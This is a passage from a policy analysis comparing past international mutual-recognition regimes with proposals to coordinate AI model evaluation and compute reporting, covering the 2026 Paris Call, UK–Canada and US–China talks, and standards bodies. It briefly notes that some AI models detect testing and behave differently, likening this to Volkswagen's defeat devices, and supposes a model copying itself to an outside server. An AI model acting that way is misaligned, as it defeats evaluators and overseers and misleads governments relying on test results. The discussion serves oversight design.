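| Few founding parties | Yes: six governments wrote the criteria | No: the OECD had 24 members | Yes: twelve countries, after two had agreed |
| An agreed quantity to measure | No: levels describe the evaluators' effort | Yes: each guideline says what to measure | Yes: one ratio, with some national choices |
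| Similar costs | Partly: vendors pay everywhere, but only some countries have laboratories | Broadly: companies in many members avoid repeat tests | No: banks short of capital had most to do |
| Inspection | Yes: members assess certification bodies | Yes: members also check the inspectors | No: outside assessments came about ten years later |
| Security exception | Yes: classified uses | No: it played no real part | No |
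| Buyers who demand the result | Yes: government purchasers | Partly: regulators demand it, not buyers | Yes: other banks and investors |
| Early start | No: three sets of criteria already existed | Yes: testing laws were new | No: members had long-established definitions |

Demand for the result is the only condition that appears in all three agreements, and only if a regulator counts as a buyer. A small number of founders, an agreed quantity and inspection each appear clearly in two. The six conditions other than demand were each missing from at least one lasting agreement, so none of them can be strictly necessary. Three cases can't establish much more than that. All three agreements survived, so comparing them can't show how they differ from agreements that failed, and someone who chose other cases might have listed different conditions.

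Europe's colour television standards split even though hardly anyone owned a colour set, so starting early isn't enough to secure a common standard. Simmons's account of the campaign against money laundering suggests that inspection isn't enough either. A country with strict bank secrecy could gain customers when the United States tightened its rules, so it had an incentive to diverge. In 1989 OECD countries set up a task force whose members reviewed each other's laws and could expel a member, but in 2001 Simmons called the results "hard fought" and far from complete. Bank capital rules had spread with much less checking because lax rules hurt a bank's reputation.

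All three lasting agreements also left governments free to be stricter or to make the final decision themselves. Only the Basel accord set a common threshold, and it produced the fiercest argument over who paid. The founders of all three were mostly allies of the United States, so these cases provide little evidence about agreements between rivals. China joined the Basel Committee in 2009, but that meant adopting a published formula, not trusting another country's secret tests.

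### How AI compares

| Condition | AI evaluation | Compute reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Few founding parties | Met: NAAIMES has ten members and already writes guidance | Met: the EU, South Korea and three American states have most of the relevant laws |
| An agreed quantity to measure | Not met: scores vary with the harness, the attempts and the scoring rule | Mostly met: all count operations, but not always from the same stages of training |
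| Similar costs | Not met: testing burdens small institutes, and each developer's models suit some tests better | Partly met: counting is cheap, but the duties that follow fall on a few developers |
| Inspection | Not met: institutes have tested together but don't inspect one another | Not met: no government checks another's counts |
| Security exception | Partly met: easy to write, but it could cover the most important tests | Mostly met: leaving out military models wouldn't affect commercial totals |
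| Buyers who demand the result | Partly met: EU law requires tests, and customers have some reason to ask for them | Partly met: the EU requires a notice, but customers have little use for the total |
| Early start | Mostly met: few laws prescribe a particular test | Partly met: thresholds are already law, though counting methods are new |

The conditions aren't equally important, so adding up the scores would be misleading. Compute reporting has a clear advantage in what it measures, but nobody outside government has much reason to punish a false count. A developer that understates its training compute loses no customers, whereas a bank with doubtful capital pays more to borrow. That makes compute reporting more like anti-money-laundering rules than bank capital rules, so it probably needs more inspection than the Basel accord had at first.

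The chemical regime is the more useful model for evaluations because it inspects laboratories as well as prescribing tests. An AI version could require a written plan before the test, complete logs and a check by somebody outside the testing team. NAAIMES already recommends some of this. Inspectors from another member could then pick a past evaluation and try to reconstruct it. This would give a government better reason to believe the score it received, though it wouldn't settle which harness is best. Members could also observe one another's evaluations, as in the security arrangement, and the joint testing exercises have given them some practice.

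Mutual acceptance of test results would probably save only a modest amount of money. Suppose developers release 30 frontier models a year, a full set of tests costs $2 million, and the markets and refusal rate match those for pesticides. The OECD's method would then put the savings at 30 × $2 million × 2.5 × 0.35, or about $53 million a year, which is small compared with the revenue of the largest developers. Shorter delays and earlier warning of dangerous abilities would be better reasons for mutual acceptance.

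### Where the comparison is weakest

A pesticide's test results stay useful because the molecule will be the same in ten years. A developer may update an AI model several times a year, so a score for the March version may be a poor guide to the one on sale in June. Security certificates have a similar problem because each applies to one version of a product, and the evaluation can take many months. If AI results go out of date that quickly, governments would gain more from recognising each other's testers in advance than from negotiating over each report.

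AI tests also go out of date faster. Laboratories can use a guideline for testing on rats for decades, but AI models keep getting better at benchmarks, so one that takes three years to agree on might be obsolete by the time it is ready. The OECD's practice of first validating a method in several laboratories would have to become much faster, or apply only to the parts of testing that change slowly, such as record-keeping and statistics.

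AI models also differ from chemicals in that some can detect when they are being tested, so an honest laboratory could follow every rule and still report a misleading result. Inspecting the laboratory wouldn't help, and every government that accepted the result would make the same mistake. The nearest precedent is Volkswagen, whose diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on the road, and the EU later added road tests to its approval rules. AI testers could similarly compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary use, but they would need records that mostly belong to the developer and contain its customers' private conversations.

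## Which states and developers could agree first?

Governments could reach a first agreement in three ways. A few allies can write common rules and let others join later, the United States and China can make a deal between themselves, or every country can negotiate in one body. Governments tried all three in 2026. The allies made the most progress on testing, but nobody seems to have made much on compute reporting.

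The political scientist Daniel Drezner argued in *All Politics Is Global* (2007) that global rules hold when the great powers agree on them and fail when they don't. He defined great powers mainly by the size of their home markets, since foreign companies will change their products to sell there. At the time he counted the United States and the European Union, but anyone applying his argument to AI would have to add China.

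Drezner expected different outcomes depending on who disagrees with whom.

| | Other states want much the same as the powers | Other states want something different |
|---|---|---|
| **The powers agree** | Harmonised standards | Club standards, which the powers press on everyone else |
| **The powers disagree** | Rival standards, with each power recruiting allies | Sham standards, which exist mostly on paper |

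The 1988 bank capital accord fits his argument, because the United States and Britain agreed on the rule between themselves and other countries followed. Colour television also fits, because the big countries disagreed and the world ended up with three systems. Frontier AI may fit less well because so few companies build the models. If OpenAI promises to let outsiders test a model, the promise also covers the version people use in countries whose governments have not signed any agreement.

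### Which standards suit which group?

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares three groups of states by how quickly they can write and revise a standard, how widely others would accept it, and how much technical expertise they have.

| Group | Speed | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 11 signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration, all US allies or partners | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds |
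| The United States and China, perhaps with the others | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| The AI committee of ISO and IEC | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) |

The paper recommends using all three groups at once, with government testing institutes taking part in each to keep the texts consistent. Once its standards were working, the first group could also submit them to ISO and IEC.

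The first example looks too optimistic. The EU and South Korea both signed the Seoul Declaration, yet their compute thresholds differ by a factor of ten. Like-minded states can apparently disagree about how much risk to accept even when they trust each other's testers. The third example is also doubtful, because the paper itself notes that NIST listed interpretability among the subjects that still need basic research. The second example has held up much better, since the United States and China's first agreement in 2026 was on how to handle incidents.

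### A small club

In a club, a few governments that already trust one another agree on a method and publish results. Other governments then adopt the method so they can use those results.

The latest attempt is the Paris Call, the joint text from President Macron's online meeting on 9 November. According to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color's report on the Élysée's announcement, the signatories want a common framework for evaluating models, built on existing arrangements and the work of NAAIMES. Tests would concentrate on cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. Signatories would publish the non-sensitive results in standardised formats and collect them in one public repository.

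The repository could be the most useful part if its format includes the settings used to produce each score, such as the harness and the number of attempts. With only benchmark names and scores, it would mostly repeat what developers already publish in their release notes.

Developers also promised to disclose known risks, admit qualified independent testers and build ways to interrupt their models. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders.

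The list of governments is short. According to the German news agency report *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken*, six states signed.

| Signed | Took part but did not sign | Not listed as taking part |
|---|---|---|
| Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | Japan, Sierra Leone, the United Kingdom, the United States (through its treasury secretary) | China, officials of the EU |

The Élysée announced that seven companies attended the meeting and signed. Libnanews reports that Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among them. BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, counts ten AI companies as signatories, perhaps because some signed without attending. It adds that Google and Meta had not signed.

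BetaKit's list includes Cohere, whose chief executive called the leading laboratories a cartel in September. Two months later, the company backed the same text as OpenAI and Anthropic. One signature is weak evidence, but it suggests that smaller developers will accept common rules more readily when governments convene the talks.

The Call relies on NAAIMES, but only two of that network's ten members, Canada and France, signed in their own names. Bahrain and Norway signed but aren't members. The Call therefore depends on testing institutes that mostly answer to governments outside it. The network's guidance is public and anyone can follow it, which makes this less of a problem. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, also offered the British institute's expertise, although his government didn't sign.

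The EU's absence could cause more trouble. France, Finland and the Netherlands are members, but the Commission's AI Office enforces European law on frontier models. If the Office asked for test results in one format and the Paris repository used another, developers would have to write two reports.

The main objection to the Call is that the governments that matter most haven't signed it. BetaKit doubts how effective the commitments can be without the United States and China. Drezner's argument implies that they shouldn't be expected to hold at all, because none of the governments of the three largest markets has signed. The companies' signatures partly answer this objection, since American developers can keep a promise about testing without the US government's endorsement. But they can also drop the promise, and the announcement includes no penalty for doing so.

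Britain and Canada have formed a smaller club. They renewed their partnership on AI security in October 2026, in a statement carried by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer (2026). They plan to:

- develop compatible security standards and pick out areas for common international ones;
- share more information, with sensitive reports going through the channels of the Five Eyes, their intelligence alliance with the United States, Australia and New Zealand;
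- hold regular exchanges on evaluation methods, and explore staff exchanges and coordinated tests.

The Five Eyes channel could help with sharing secret test questions, which the Paris repository can't do. If each holder carries a 2 per cent yearly risk of a leak, as assumed earlier, the overall risk falls from about 18 per cent with ten holders to 4 per cent with two. Two governments that already exchange intelligence can safely show each other much more than members of a public network can. Their institutes have also worked on the same joint test.

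Britain and Canada therefore look like good candidates for the first real recognition of AI test results, though they haven't promised it. They speak of standards that would "enable recognition" of good security practices, but a government can recognise that a laboratory is well run and still repeat its tests. Everyone outside the alliance would also have to take the results on trust.

### Washington and Beijing

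A deal between the United States and China would cover the home countries of most leading developers. If the two agreed on how to test a model for cyberattack abilities, most developers would have to learn the method, and other governments would have less reason to write their own. The 2024 paper predicts that standards backed by both powers will spread for this reason.

The United States and China took the first step in September. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that after a three-day summit in Washington, both governments announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents. The summit produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. The American announcement called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese statement called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

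A plan to exchange practices for testing models before release followed in November. On 20 November, after his return from Shenzhen, President Trump told reporters that he and President Xi had agreed to create "joint guardrails". The NPR report *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (WGCU, 2026) notes that nobody had announced what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

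In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) found three elements common to how countries and organisations prepare for nuclear accidents, epidemics and failures of critical infrastructure: a promise to notify and coordinate, procedures that work together, and a standing place to meet. The September channel may provide the meeting place, but the two governments would still have to specify which events each must report, how soon and to whom.

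Even the word "incident" needs a definition. The EU and California define it differently, and they have far more in common than the United States and China do. Nuclear officials have agreed terms for classifying accidents, so they don't have to argue about them during one. AI incidents would be harder to classify. If a model copied itself to an outside server and then did nothing, one government could call that an emergency while the other called it a software fault.

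Exchanging test practices would require each side to reveal less than exchanging results. American testers could explain how they bring out a model's best performance without revealing test questions or any model's scores. Neither side would gain much by cheating, because if one gave a useless account of its methods, the other would probably do the same. But each side would also learn less, since the Chinese government would know how Americans look for dangerous abilities but not whether they had found any.

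Mengesha gives a reason to think that shared methods would still help. He cites experiments in which players had to contribute enough, between them, to avert a climate catastrophe. When they didn't know where the danger point lay, contributions collapsed, even among players who wanted to cooperate and understood the stakes. Washington and Beijing know little about where the danger point lies in AI. If their testers used comparable methods and got similar results, each government would have more reason to expect the other to act on a warning. (The players were not governments, and real negotiators can talk for years.)

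This route excludes all other states and developers. Mistral would have to accept tests that no French official had helped write, and countries that only buy AI would have no say in the tests either. The 2024 paper adds that such talks would probably be private, mostly without industry or civil society.

The main objection is distrust. The paper predicted that American suspicion of Chinese influence in standards bodies would be the biggest barrier, but that a small forum might get around it. Distrust has since spread well beyond standards. At the press conference where he announced the guardrails, Trump also said he would accept selling China no chips, WGCU reports. Chip sales are one of the few things Washington could offer in return for access to Chinese test results. In 2004, it offered to ease some export restrictions when the two countries settled their dispute over Wi-Fi security. Chinese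 negotiators can't plan around an offer that Washington might withdraw a week later.

Still, a two-power deal suits Trump better than the other routes. He announced the guardrails a day after telling Asia-Pacific leaders that he opposed "globalist regulation", and he stressed that they would be for "the two of us".

The next chance to publish a joint text is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump has said that Xi will attend, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). In July, *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) reported that the United States had stripped down the agenda. The main themes are deregulation, energy security and new technologies, and the organisers didn't invite South Africa, according to Mediafax's *Putin l-a refuzat pe Trump*. The members therefore look very unlikely to all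 agree on a common testing rule. A short American-Chinese text is more plausible, and it would have some value if it named the agencies responsible, defined an incident and listed what each side will disclose about its tests.

### One body for everyone

The oldest universal route is the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC. In August 2024 it had 39 participating and 26 observing members. The United States and China take part, along with countries such as Brazil, India and Rwanda. Each country has one representative and an equal vote. The committee's work carries more legal weight than that of a group with restricted membership, because WTO rules favour standards from bodies open to all WTO members.

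The committee works slowly. It normally revises a standard every five years, though it can choose to start earlier, so a testing method it finished in 2027 might remain unchanged until 2032. It acts on proposals from its members and doesn't set its own agenda. Most of its standards cost money to read. EU member states have seats on the committee, but the EU itself does not.

Formal membership can also hide who shapes a country's position. According to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, most national standards bodies lack deep knowledge of AI and rely on domestic advisers. In a country with one large AI company, that company may end up writing the national position. The paper proposes making government testing institutes the main advisers instead. That would help Britain or Singapore, which have them, but a country without an institute would keep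 the same advisers.

The second universal body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, has a wider mandate but less power. The UN General Assembly created it in August 2025, together with a scientific panel of 40 experts, and governments planned to meet in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The Dialogue is a forum for discussion that covers only non-military AI and can't impose standards. Every UN member can attend, though small delegations may struggle to follow technical talks.

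An earlier declaration shows what such a wide group can agree on. Agence Europe's *AI Summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress* reports that many of the countries at a February 2025 summit, including China and India, called for a "global dialogue" on AI governance. About 60 countries signed the declaration, but the United States and Britain refused, and the British government complained that it offered too little practical clarity. Olson, in *Paris AI summit's pinky promises aren't enough to keep us safe*, also criticized its vague goals and wanted it to make the companies' voluntary testing promises mandatory.

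Five of the six states behind the 2026 Paris Call appear on the list of 2025 signatories published by the Prime Minister of Canada. So do China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, which were not among the first signatories of the later text. About 60 states signed the 2025 text, compared with six for the 2026 one, which included common evaluations and published results. The comparison is a little unfair, because the first text came out of a large summit, while the second came out of one online meeting and remains open for signature. Even so, it suggests that governments sign more readily when a text commits them to little.

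China has proposed a third body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang presented the idea in July 2025 and offered Shanghai as a possible headquarters. China argues that poorer countries should get more access to AI and more say in its rules, which appeals to states that haven't been invited to join any other group.

One objection is that American officials would distrust a body based in Shanghai about as much as Chinese officials would distrust one based in Washington. If the United States and its allies stayed out, the organisation could still spread Chinese test methods among its members. Whatever the organisation was called, those methods would be a rival standard in Drezner's terms.

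### Where is compute reporting?

None of these initiatives has announced a duty to report training compute.

| Agreement or body | On evaluation | On compute |
|---|---|---|
| Paris Call | Common framework, standardised publication | No duty in the Élysée's announcement, as ABC Color reports it |
| UK–Canada partnership | Exchange of methods, possible joint tests | Not mentioned |
| US–China talks | Exchange of testing practices | Nothing announced |
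| ISO/IEC committee | A draft testing document | No agreed counting rule |
| UN Global Dialogue | Discussion of safe AI | A resource that poorer countries lack |
| China's proposed organisation | Cooperation in general terms | A resource to share |

When diplomats do discuss compute, they usually discuss how to get more of it. In the Government of Canada's *Canada-Norway Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation* (2026), ministers from the two countries, which both later signed the Paris Call, agreed to explore expanding access to computing capacity and working on safer frontier models. Neither item requires anyone to measure the compute used in a training run.

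Diplomats may leave compute reporting out because it seems too technical for a summit. The unit is already common, and regulators could settle most of the remaining differences by email. Diplomats may also avoid it because a reporting duty is only worth having if somebody checks the totals, and no leader wants to propose inspections. Developers also regard the totals as trade secrets. A lack of research may be another reason. The 2024 paper notes that NIST listed "AI resource consumption" among the subjects that need more scientific work before standardisation. That phrase covers more than training compute, though, and the basic compute count is better understood than most evaluations.

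The EU, South Korea, California, New York and Illinois could agree on compute reporting first. They already have compute thresholds in law, so their regulators have a use for the worksheet with subtotals described earlier, and each could keep its own threshold. This group differs from the one that signed in Paris.

American states can work with foreign governments on common standards without a treaty. California, for example, has run a joint carbon market with the Canadian province of Quebec since 2014, which requires both to measure emissions in compatible ways. The federal government might object to a similar arrangement for AI, given its campaign against state AI laws, though it would have less to object to if the arrangement set a shared worksheet rather than a shared threshold.

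### Do clubs widen or harden?

A club of states that follow a common testing procedure can grow until it includes every state. Suppose there are ten states, and each gains 1 a year for every other state whose test results it can use. Following the common procedure costs each member 3 a year. A state with no procedure of its own will join a club of four, because it gains 4 and pays 3. The next such state gains 5, so the club keeps growing until all ten are in.

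Suppose the ten states have already split into two clubs of five. A state that switched clubs would gain access to five states' results and lose access to four, a net gain of one. If the burden of switching is equivalent to losing four states' results a year, the state stays where it is. If the clubs have six and four members, moving to the larger one brings a net gain of three, which is still too little. If they have seven and three, the net gain is five, so the smaller club starts to break up.

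Unlike the ten states in this example, real states aren't equal. American results are worth far more than Norwegian ones, because so many of the strongest models are American. A club that includes the United States could attract members quickly even if it were small. The Paris Call has six states and some important companies, but its governments may have too few results of their own to attract others.

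The agreements to recognise other countries' computer-security certificates and chemical tests both gained members, though the computer-security agreement later reduced what members had to recognise. In both cases the founders wanted more members, and most newcomers had no rival system to defend. The division over colour television standards became entrenched because France and West Germany each had a system to sell and recruited allies for it.

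In June, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *ماكرون يبحث عن طريقة لتجاوز حظر ترامب على نماذج «أنثروبيك»* (2026), Macron said he was working on a "platform" for democracies to set common standards and share information about cybersecurity. He also wanted to keep the most advanced models away from authoritarian governments. Meanwhile, the G7 discussed giving vetted "trusted partners" access to those models. A group that rewards members with access gives friendly states a strong reason to join and China an equally strong reason to form its own.

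By November the French project looked more open. Bahrain, which few people consider a democracy, was among the first to sign the Paris Call, and any state can still join. The June platform and the November text may be separate plans, so this is only weak evidence that the group would accept a wider membership.

Testing methods will probably spread beyond the groups that write them, because they are mostly public and easy to copy, and American testers helped write the main guidance. If the United States drew on that guidance in its exchange with China, Chinese testers could end up using parts of it without their government joining any group. Access to models, chips and secret test questions is much more likely to divide countries into blocs, because part of their value comes from being able to withhold them.

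Britain could do the most to expand the group soon. It takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and Burnham has promised to make AI its central focus. Britain belongs to NAAIMES alongside the United States, has a partnership with Canada, and has not signed the Paris Call. It could offer the G20 NAAIMES's testing guidance without asking Trump or Xi to endorse a text that either of them had declined to sign.
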